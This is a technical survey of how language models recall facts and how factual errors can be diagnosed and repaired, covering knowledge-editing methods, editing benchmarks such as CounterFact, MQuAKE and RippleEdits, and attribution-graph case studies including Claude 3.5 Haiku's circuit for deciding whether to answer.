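# From circuit diagnosis to repair of incorrect facts in language models

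## Factual recall, factual errors and what counts as a repair

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. After training on very large amounts of text, it completes many factual statements correctly and others incorrectly. Interpretability is the study of how the network turns input into output. Its newer methods can trace a single answer back to the internal components that produced it. This suggests that factual errors could be fixed much as software is debugged, by finding the component at fault, changing it, and checking that the error is gone. Whether this works has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on what counts as a repair. An edited model may give the corrected answer to one question but return to the old answer when the wording changes slightly, and it may get several other facts wrong that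 it previously got right.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a stack of layers with the same design. Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The model first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, small models by present standards but common in this research, have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Each token then becomes a vector, and each layer adds something to that vector. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

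$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m$ from its MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Nothing in it disappears unless a later component subtracts it, so later layers can read what earlier layers wrote.

Attention heads are the only components that move information from one token position to another. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then adds in a weighted mix of information from them. A head at the final "of" can put most of its weight on "Tower" and so bring information about the tower to the position where the model produces its answer. The MLP works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix to get a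 score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The model answers "Paris" if "Paris" has the highest logit.

What an MLP contributes is less obvious. Most work on factual repair starts from a reading by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out bias terms, an MLP layer computes

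$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each key $k_i$ is a row of the layer's first weight matrix, each value $v_i$ is a row of its second, and $f$ is a simple function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. When $x$ aligns strongly with $k_i$, the layer adds a large multiple of $v_i$ to the residual stream. The layer therefore behaves something like a lookup table. For example, a key that responds to text about the Eiffel Tower could be paired with a value that raises the logit of "Paris".

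Graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 training passages that most activated each of 160 keys, sampled from a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. They found at least one pattern for every key. The pattern was often a shared last word in the lower layers and more often a topic, such as television shows, in the upper layers. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token that a value promoted most matched the actual next token of its key's top passage up to 3.5% of the time, far above chance (0.0004%) but still rare. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual pair. The lookup table is therefore a fair description of the arithmetic, but it doesn't guarantee that each fact is stored in a single key-value pair.

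Geva and colleagues (2023) gave what has become the usual account of how MLP and attention layers together recall a fact. Early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token ("Tower"). Information about the relation ("is in the city of") travels to the final position, where attention heads in later layers extract the attribute that the relation calls for. Silencing ten consecutive early MLP layers cut the share of subject-related words in the subject's vector by about 88%, while silencing attention layers cut it by less than 30%. Blocking the final position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. In 68.2% of prompts to GPT-2, the eventual answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer. The same answer had ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector,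 so the heads were selecting it from among the many attributes there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had already identified the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token as decisive for recall.

This account simplifies what the models do. In 31.3% of prompts, MLP layers also promoted the final answer directly. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) divides the extraction step further. Some heads attend mainly to the subject and bring over attributes the prompt did not ask for, some attend mainly to the relation, and mixed heads do both, while the MLPs boost many candidate answers at once. The model outputs the answer with the highest total from all these contributions. A more important limit for repair is that Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. Their account therefore describes successful recall, and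 wrong answers may arise in some other way.

### Facts, edits and interventions

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in the city of, Paris), or $(s, r, o)$ for short. An edit replaces the object $o$ with a new object $o^*$, which Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) write as $(s, r, o \rightarrow o^*)$ in *MQuAKE*.

This notation covers two different tasks. In a counterfactual edit, $o$ is true and $o^*$ is false. For example, a researcher might edit the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, to test whether the edit works. In the correction of a native error, $o$ is the unedited model's wrong answer and $o^*$ is the truth. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, distinguish modifying a fact the model already encodes from injecting one it lacks. With an injection,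 there may be no $o$ to replace.

Meng and colleagues tested their method on false statements to which the model assigns low probability, because a successful edit proves little if the model already gives the new answer a fairly high probability. This shows whether a method can write a fact into a model, but it is less clear whether the method can correct one, because the starting points differ. A counterfactual edit typically overwrites something that the model recalls well, and the new "fact" conflicts with related knowledge. For example, moving the Eiffel Tower out of Paris conflicts with the tower's river, its country and everything else the model has learned about Paris. A native error, meaning one the model already makes, may be harder to locate because it may rest on a weak association or on none. However, its correction will usually agree with the model's other facts, which could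 make the edit easier to absorb. Experiments on native errors are needed to measure the net effect.

A feature is a direction in the model's activations (the vectors it computes while running) that tends to stand for one recognisable concept, such as Paris or currencies. Researchers find features by training a sparse dictionary, an auxiliary model that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. The MLP's own key-value pairs may be almost as easy to interpret, judging by the title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

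A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. Yao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, find circuits by deletion. They cut one connection $e$ at a time and measure how much the log-probability of the right answer falls,

$$S(e) = \log G(o \mid s, r) - \log G_{/e}(o \mid s, r)$$

where $G$ is the full model and $G_{/e}$ the model without that connection. If the fall stays below a threshold, the connection goes. In GPT-2 Medium, circuits with less than 10% of the full graph kept more than 70% of the original performance, where success meant that the right token appeared among the top ten. An attribution graph serves a similar purpose for a single prompt, with active features as its nodes and the size of each contribution on its edges.

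Steering changes activations while the model runs, for example by adding a multiple of the Paris feature to the residual stream. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the old behaviour returns when the intervention stops. A weight edit is a lasting, targeted change to the parameters, meant to alter one or more facts. The best-known editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, use a locate-then-edit approach. They find where a fact seems to be stored and overwrite it there.

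### Five kinds of native error

Wrong answers have different causes, which accuracy scores don't distinguish. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites an existing taxonomy that divides these causes into factual gaps, outdated knowledge and reasoning failures. Repairing an error requires a slightly finer division into facts the model never learned, facts it learned wrongly, facts that have changed since it learned them, facts it stores but fails to recall, and separate facts it stores but fails to combine.

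Amplifying features cannot recover a fact that the model never learned. The model may well have a feature for the right answer, such as the concept of Paris, but it has no link from the subject to that feature. An experimenter who amplifies the feature by hand is supplying the fact, and the same intervention would produce "Paris" for other subjects too. The fact has to come from outside the model, through a document in the prompt, further training or a weight edit.

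When a model has learned a fact wrongly, repairing it means overwriting the incorrect association. Suppressing that association is only a partial repair, because the next most likely answer takes its place and may also be false. It is hard to tell by questioning a model whether it learned a fact wrongly or never learned it, because it does not give the right answer in either case. A wrong answer that stays the same across many wordings suggests that the model learned something false, though a model can also guess consistently.

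Outdated facts were true when the training data was written. Zhong and colleagues use the example of the British prime minister changing from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, an update that is now outdated too. Tracing this kind of error through the model may show every component working normally. The repair must bring in the new object from outside the model and should preserve the old one as a fact about the past, so that the model can still answer who was prime minister in 2020.

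Recall failures are the natural target for circuit diagnosis because the model already contains the right answer. Yao and colleagues traced one such failure but did not try to repair it. On the prompt "The official currency of Malaysia is called", both the right answer, "Ringgit", and the wrong one, "Malaysian", build up in the residual stream before layer 15. An attention head at about that depth then extracts the wrong one, and later layers do not correct the error.

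Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, measured how often three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters give wrong answers about facts they know. They asked each question six times with a neutral prompt. If the model never gave the right answer, they counted it as ignorant of the fact. If it gave the right answer every time, they asked again with changed prompts, and the models then got between 4% and 24% of these well-known facts wrong. The highest rates came from prompts that contained deliberate false examples, so those errors came partly from the prompt. With a plain instruction to be factual and precise, the models still got 4% to 12% wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

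Errors of combination occur when a model can recall each fact but fails to chain them. For example, the two-hop question "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" requires identifying the prime minister, the unstated bridge entity, and then recalling that person's spouse. Zhong and colleagues built their benchmark only from chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact. The unedited model still answered only 40.5% of the multi-hop questions, even though a question counted as answered if any one of three wordings succeeded. Since the individual facts are already right, the repair has to change how the model carries the result of one step into the next.

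Two results suggest that matching the repair to the kind of error is worth the trouble. Simhi and colleagues put a sentence in front of each question that asked for factual, precise answers regardless of any issues in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on facts that the model demonstrably had, and between 0.8% and 3.2% of the errors on facts that it lacked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, obtained a similar split by letting models reason before they answer. They count a fact $f$ as encoded if the model can complete it in at least one context that resembles its source, and as known if the model answers every question about it:

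$$\text{encoded: } \exists q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\quad \text{known: } \forall q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

where $E_f$ holds two tasks that supply the original passage up to the missing name, $Q_f$ holds four questions (two wordings in each direction), and $g(q)$ is the share of correct answers among eight attempts. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and only 5% to 20% of the facts that were not encoded.

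The mix of errors also shifts with scale. On 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encode 95% to 98%, yet fail to recall about a quarter to a third without reasoning, and 11% to 12% even with it. Within the Gemma3 family, the share of facts that a model has not encoded falls from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Much of the research on editing uses small models, so unencoded facts may cause a far larger share of the errors it studies than of the errors in current systems. There is reason for some caution about the size of the recall problem. The benchmark applies a strict standard, under which a fact does not count as known if the model answers in one direction but fails in reverse. It also leaves out facts that change over time, so it cannot detect outdated answers.

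### Tests and benchmarks

Five tests cover most of what we want from a repair. Reliability is how often the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Paraphrase generalization is how often it gives that answer to reworded versions of the prompt. Locality is how far unrelated facts and abilities stay unchanged. Propagation is how often the model uses the corrected fact to answer other questions that depend on it. Survival is how much of the repair remains after later edits to other facts.

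Suppose a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, and someone applies the edit (Australia, capital, Sydney → Canberra). The numbers below are invented.

| Test | Questions | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The edited prompt, 10 times | "Canberra" 10 times | 100% |
| Paraphrase generalization | 20 rewordings | "Canberra" 17 times | 85% |
| Locality | 50 other facts, all correct before the edit | 46 still correct | 92% |
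| Propagation | 20 two-hop questions, such as which lake lies in the middle of Australia's capital | 5 correct | 25% |
| Survival | The same 20 rewordings, after 100 further edits | "Canberra" 12 times | 60% |

The locality questions should include near neighbours, such as the capital of New Zealand and the largest city in Australia (Sydney), because damage is most likely there. The choice of tests can also determine whether a repair looks successful. The harmonic mean of the first three scores is 92%, but three quarters of the consequences are still wrong.

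That average is the main score for CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset of 21,919 counterfactual edits. Each record has two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects. An edit counts as effective when the new object becomes more probable than the original one, even though some other token can be more probable than both. Other scores measure whether longer generated text stays fluent and fits the new fact.

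The older zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction), a question-answering dataset with paraphrases written by people, measures reliability and paraphrase generalization. It also tests locality, but its unrelated facts are so remote that the test hardly detects damage. When Meng and colleagues used it on GPT-2 XL, the unedited model scored 24.2% on unrelated facts and every method scored between 23.2% and 24.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new statement) looked harmless at 23.2%, but it lowered the score on CounterFact's neighbouring subjects from 78.1% to 40.4%.

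MQuAKE tests whether an edit carries through to questions that chain two to four facts. MQuAKE-CF uses counterfactual edits, while MQuAKE-T uses 1,868 cases in which a fact really changed between 2021 and 2023, mostly because someone new took office. After ROME edited GPT-J, the model could recall 88.3% of the edited counterfactual facts when tested on them one by one, but its accuracy on the multi-hop questions fell to 7.4%. A single multi-hop score doesn't show which step failed, so *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the edited step, the unedited step and the whole question separately. This should be standard practice, because a model that never knew the unedited fact can fail the whole question even if the edit worked.

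RippleEdits, by Cohen and colleagues, contains about 5,000 edits and checks six kinds of consequence. In its running example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. Logical generalization tests whether the new sibling now has Prince as a sibling. Compositionality I tests whether the model can give the profession of Prince's sibling, and Compositionality II whether it can name the sibling of Prince when he is identified only as the founder of Paisley Park Records. Subject aliasing tests the edited fact using his full name, Prince Roger Nelson. Preservation checks that his real sister Tyka is still listed as a sibling, and relation specificity that his mother has not changed. Some of the edits are recent real facts. Others are random falsehoods, which Cohen and colleagues describe as simulating the correction of wrong predictions, although these edits introduce errors rather than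 correct them, as when London becomes the capital of France.

Scores on RippleEdits need careful reading. On 100 edits about famous entities, *SUIT* (2025) reports 0.000 on Compositionality II for three weight-editing methods, while two of them score 1.000 on subject aliasing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that RippleEdits evaluates only edits that pass an initial check. In its experiments, between 18 and 99 of 100 edits remained, depending on the condition, so two methods may be tested on different questions. Papers also choose which of the six criteria to report, and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) reports four.

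None of these standard scores measures whether a repair survives later ones. MQuAKE applies the edits for up to 3,000 questions all at once, whereas errors in a working model are found one after another.

### Three senses in which a repair may generalize

In papers on model editing, "generalization" usually means that an edit carries over to rewordings of the question. Passing this test shows at least that the new answer depends on the question's content and not on one exact wording. MQuAKE and RippleEdits measure propagation, a more demanding form of generalization in which the edit carries over to the new fact's consequences.

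A repair can also generalize to other errors with the same cause. If one attention head makes the model pick "Malaysian" over "Ringgit", the same head may cause errors about other currencies, and changing it might correct several of them. The four benchmarks do not test for this, because they supply the correct object for each fact they edit. A proper test would trace a group of errors to a shared component, derive the repair from some of them, and score it on the rest and on prompts where the component already worked correctly.

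Some evidence hints that errors share causes. Yao and colleagues find that in wrong answers, the attention head that should carry the fact to the final position is often missing or selects the wrong information. Calderon and colleagues find that recall failures cluster. Gemini-3-Pro encodes facts from rarely read Wikipedia pages almost as often as facts from popular ones (94.5% against 99.5%), but among encoded facts it directly recalls 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Simhi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal states under one kind of prompt, and it could predict such errors under another. These findings are correlational, and showing that many errors depend on a supposed cause would require intervening on it. Diagnosis still has the most to offer for this sense of generalization, because a method that writes in corrections one fact at a time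 cannot fix errors that nobody has noticed yet.

### Controls for crediting the diagnosis

A repair can succeed for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis behind it, because a strong enough intervention at any of many places in a model will make it produce a chosen word. To credit the diagnosis, an experiment has to show that the same effort would have done worse without it.

A repair should at least be compared with changing the same number of features or weights, by the same amount, at a random location outside the one diagnosed. Yao and colleagues ran a similar control on their circuits. Random connected subgraphs of the same size scored zero on all fourteen types of knowledge tested, while the real circuits averaged 0.47. In a separate experiment, they removed the attention heads that became active when the prompt contained worked examples. On one task, this cut performance from 62.2 to 32.6,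 while removing randomly chosen heads cut it only to 58.2. These controls support the circuit as an explanation of the behaviour, but they didn't test a repair. A random location is also an easy control to beat, because most places in a network are poor places to intervene.

A stricter comparison is with the best location found by search, which means trying the repair in many places and keeping the one that works best. Meng and colleagues did this for ROME, applying it at each combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, roughly the location their tracing had identified. This agreement supports the tracing, but it also means that trial and error would have found the same location, so in this case the diagnosis only saved effort. For a fair comparison, the search must use different facts from those in the final score,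 or it will select locations that did well by chance.

The last control is a repair made without any diagnosis, such as fine-tuning on the correct statement, placing the correction in the prompt, or retrieving it from a store of facts when a question calls for it. Cohen and colleagues found that stating the edit in the prompt beat the weight-editing methods they tried on RippleEdits, though it too left much room for improvement. Each method needs to be tested in all five ways, because simple methods can do very well on some of the tests. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on CounterFact made the new answer more probable than the original in 100% of cases and in 87.9% of paraphrases, but damaged neighbouring facts, as described above. A correction in the prompt also has to be there every time, whereas a weight edit is made only once. This control should be hardest to beat on facts that the model never learned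 or that have since changed, because the right answer then has to come from outside the model, and anyone who has it can put it straight into the prompt.

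## Diagnosing a wrong answer with an attribution graph

An attribution graph starts from a token that a model has produced, such as "Malaysian" where the right answer was "Ringgit", and works backwards to the features and prompt words that led to it. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed the standard method on an 18-layer research model, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

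### Building the graph

The first step is to replace the model's MLPs with something easier to read. A single MLP neuron usually responds to many unrelated concepts, so a graph of neurons is hard to interpret. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to produce nearly the same output, but it works through a very long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream as the MLP at layer $\ell$ reads it, the feature activations $z^{\ell}$ and the estimate $\hat m^{\ell}$ of the MLP's output are

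$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right) \qquad\quad \hat m^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

The encoder matrix detects features, the decoder matrices hold what each feature writes to each layer, and JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the gap between $\hat m^{\ell}$ and the true output $m^{\ell}$, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

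The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token. The one for Haiku had 30 million, with about 235 active. Both lose some information, with normalized reconstruction errors of 11.5% and 21.7%, and such errors can compound from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with transcoder features in place of its MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so this check, like the standard account of factual recall, leaves out wrong answers.

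The next step is to build a local replacement model, which reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly on one prompt. The researchers run the original model on that prompt, record its attention patterns and the denominators of its normalization layers, which rescale the residual stream, and treat these numbers as constants. At every layer and token they also add an error term, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines as the MLP's output minus the transcoder's reconstruction, $m^{\ell} - \hat m^{\ell}$. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the error terms absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. The exact match is therefore guaranteed and is not evidence that the features are the right ones.

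With attention and normalization frozen, the remaining interactions between features are linear, and contributions simply add up. The edge from an active feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the weight

$$c_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads, both along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. The input to $t$, before the threshold applies, is the sum of its incoming edges. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method offers no account of where they come from.

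Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. A feature may matter mostly through other features, which means that its direct edge to the answer is a poor guide to its importance. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry $A_{t,s}$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes directly from $s$. The matrix $A^2$ gives the influence along two-step paths, $A^3$ along three-step paths, and so on. Total influence is the sum over paths of every length:

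$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose the answer draws 0.6 of its input from feature F1 and 0.4 from F2, and F2 draws half of its own input from F1. With rows and columns in the order answer, F1, F2,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

F1's total influence on the answer is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Because this calculation discards signs, a feature that lowers the answer's logit can score as high as one that raises it. A researcher diagnosing an error needs to know which the feature does, and has to check the original edges to find out.

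The default pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features and how much through error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the answer's total influence that goes all the way back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score takes, for every node, the share of its input that does not come from error nodes, and averages these shares with each node weighted by its influence on the answer. To continue the example, let F1 draw all its input from the prompt's tokens, and let the other half of F2's input come from an error node. The tokens then have a total influence of 0.8 and the error node 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the replacement score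 is 0.8. For completeness, the answer has weight 1, F1 has 0.8 and F2 has 0.4, which gives

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.8 + 0.4} \approx 0.91$$

Completeness is the more lenient score because it gives partial credit for paths that lead back to an error node. In two graphs of the same prompt that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, the cross-layer transcoder scores 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness, while per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, score 0.37 and 0.78. A newer design in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored 0.617 and 0.902 across 100 prompts, the best of the four architectures compared in that paper. By these measures, a sizeable part of the computation still starts in error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

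Researchers do the last step by hand. They read the passages that activate each feature most strongly, label the feature, and merge features with similar roles into a supernode. For example, the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. In its graph, one path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote naming a sport, which raise the logits of both "basketball" and "football". Another runs from features for Michael Jordan to features about basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Suppressing either the Jordan group or the sport group had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other group, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

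Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, and tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It comes with ready-made transcoders for several Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, which spares users the heavy computation of training their own. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 3,844 hours on an H100 processor. The library can also trace the difference between two logits. This suits the diagnosis of a wrong answer, because features that support "Malaysian" and "Ringgit" equally cancel out, leaving only what favored one over the other.

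Hanna and colleagues used their library to repeat an experiment from Anthropic's companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma-2 2B gave "Austin" a probability of 44.1%, and the graph contained features for Texas, the bridge entity. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4 and amplified features for California tenfold. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%, and "Austin" fell to 8.7%. The features found with the graph control which state's capital the model names, but the experiment turned a true answer into a false one, so it resembles a temporary counterfactual edit more than a correction.

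### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer

Anthropic's companion paper also contains the best-known diagnosis of a native error. Lindsey and colleagues began with a name that the model does not recognise. Haiku completes the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with a guess, pickleball. When a user asks the same question in a chat, Haiku responds with an apology that it cannot find a record of such a person. It has been trained as an assistant not to guess, and the graph of the first word of the apology suggests how the model avoids guessing.

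Features related to sports push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes harder towards declining. Features that are active on almost any chat prompt directly activate this group, so declining seems to be the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names add to the effect, and they also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

When Haiku is asked about Michael Jordan, it answers, and its "can't answer" features are inactive or only weakly active. The graph shows Jordan-related features activating "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. This suggests that the model answers when something about the question is familiar enough to override its default of declining.

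This predicts a mistake when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing, because the default would still switch off. Asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Haiku gives "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features found on the Jordan prompt were also active here, though more weakly. For Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, none of the "known answer" features were active, and Haiku said that it could not name a paper with confidence.

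Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model to test the account.

| Question | Unmodified answer | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Refusal | Activate "known answer" and "known entity" features | False answer: a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | True ("Basketball") | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes an expression of uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" |
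| Michael Jordan's sport | True ("Basketball") | Activate "unknown name" features | No refusal, contrary to expectation |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Refusal | Activate "known answer" features | False answer, with a stronger effect at higher activation |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | False | Strongly suppress "known answer" and "known entity" features | Refusal |

None of these interventions turned a false answer into a true one. The Karpathy result is the closest to a repair, since replacing a false statement with an admission of ignorance is some improvement. But the circuit controls whether the model answers, not which paper it names, so no setting of these features could be expected to supply a correct title. The experiment also doesn't establish whether Haiku had stored the title of any paper that Karpathy did write. If it had, the error was a failure of recall, and a better diagnosis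 would look for the point where the model favored another title over the right one. Otherwise, refusing was the best answer available without outside information. Later attempts to correct answers by steering, and methods such as SCAN and Circuit-Diff that edit the features a graph selects, try to change the content of the answer instead.

The Jordan experiment also gives a reason not to make this repair permanent. Suppressing "known answer" features removed a false answer about Karpathy, but the same kind of change sometimes stopped the model from answering correctly about Jordan. The locality of a permanent version depends on how many correct answers it would remove, and measuring that would take a large set of questions about both familiar and unfamiliar people.

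The interventions support the general picture more than its details. They needed strengths that were high compared with the features' activations on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues take this and the failed attempt to make the model refuse the Jordan question as signs that they had found only part of the mechanism. High strengths also make it more important to compare the effect with that of equally large changes to other features. Still, the Karpathy diagnosis has some independent support from earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues. Using sparse autoencoders, a related type of dictionary, they also found features for known and unknown entities that affect whether a model treats a question as answerable.

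### Failures on standard benchmarks

Case studies show that a method can work, but they are usually chosen because the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published were successes. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead started from failures on ordinary benchmarks and asked how many they could analyse at all.

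Their method does without transcoders, which in their view take too much computation and expertise and suit only short prompts. It explains the difference between the logit of the wrong token and that of a better alternative,

$$\Delta \ell = h \cdot \left(u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{right}}\right)$$

where $h$ is the final vector in the residual stream and each $u$ is the column of the output matrix for that token. A technique called layer-wise relevance propagation then divides this difference among the vectors in the layer below, and repeats the process down to the input. The nodes of the resulting graph are whole activation vectors, each for one token at one layer. This makes the method fast enough for agent tasks with prompts of over 12,000 tokens on average. The price is that the nodes carry no labels such as "Texas". They point to a place in the model, and the researcher has to work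 out what happens there.

Even finding the two tokens to compare was difficult. Four language models each proposed the first token at which an output went wrong, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed. Replacing the wrong token with the alternative had to bring the model back to a correct solution. The original model's logit for the wrong token also had to exceed its logit for the alternative by more than 1, which makes the wrong token more than about 2.7 times as likely.

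| Benchmark | Task | Failures collected | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long agent tasks | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% |

In total, about 196 of 926 failures (21%) qualified, so the method could explain at most that share under these rules. Tan and colleagues conclude that attribution gave informative signals for some of the qualifying failures but not others. Looser rules would admit more failures, but they would mean comparing the wrong token with one that does not lead to a right answer either.

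These numbers apply only partly to factual errors, because the failures come from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and none of the benchmarks mainly tests recall. A wrong fact is often easier to pin down than a wrong program, since the error usually sits in one name or date and the correct alternative is known. However, in every failure that passed the strict test, changing one output token fixed the result before anyone had looked inside the model. A repair based on the attribution would have to do more than that, for instance by preventing similar failures where nobody supplies the right token.

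### What a graph can miss

Freezing the attention patterns completely hides one common source of error. The graph shows what information an attention head moves from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the source token. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku correctly picks option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. On further investigation, the researchers found three features that mark correct options, but these act by directing attention, so the graph left out their role. They report many prompts on which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

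An attribution graph may not fully explain the Malaysian currency error, which Yao and colleagues traced to an attention head. If that head attends to the wrong place, the graph would show the wrong information arriving but not why the head attended there. Later work at Anthropic has begun to trace attention as well, and Hanna and colleagues list attribution from attention patterns among the features still to be added to their library.

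Error nodes are a different sort of problem, because the graph shows where they are. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. They attribute this partly to the limited size of their dictionaries, which cannot hold a feature for every concept a model might know. If so, error nodes should be most common for obscure people and places. Calderon and colleagues found that these are also the subjects on which models most often fail to recall what they know, so the graphs may be least complete where factual errors are most common. This inference is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

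The standard attribution graph includes only active features, so it can miss important features that are inactive. On the Karpathy question, the model went wrong because its "can't answer" features were inactive when they should have been active. The researchers knew to look for these features only because they had already compared prompts about a known and an unknown person. Diagnosing a false answer this way requires a matching prompt on which the model behaves properly.

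Labelling features by hand also introduces errors. Even for addition, where researchers can check a feature against every possible pair of numbers, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They tried to group features automatically but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work. The simplified diagrams that readers usually see have no replacement or completeness score, because they leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a similar gap in earlier work on circuits built from sparse autoencoders, where the circuits that people interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21. A score of 1 would mean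 that the circuit alone matches the full model.

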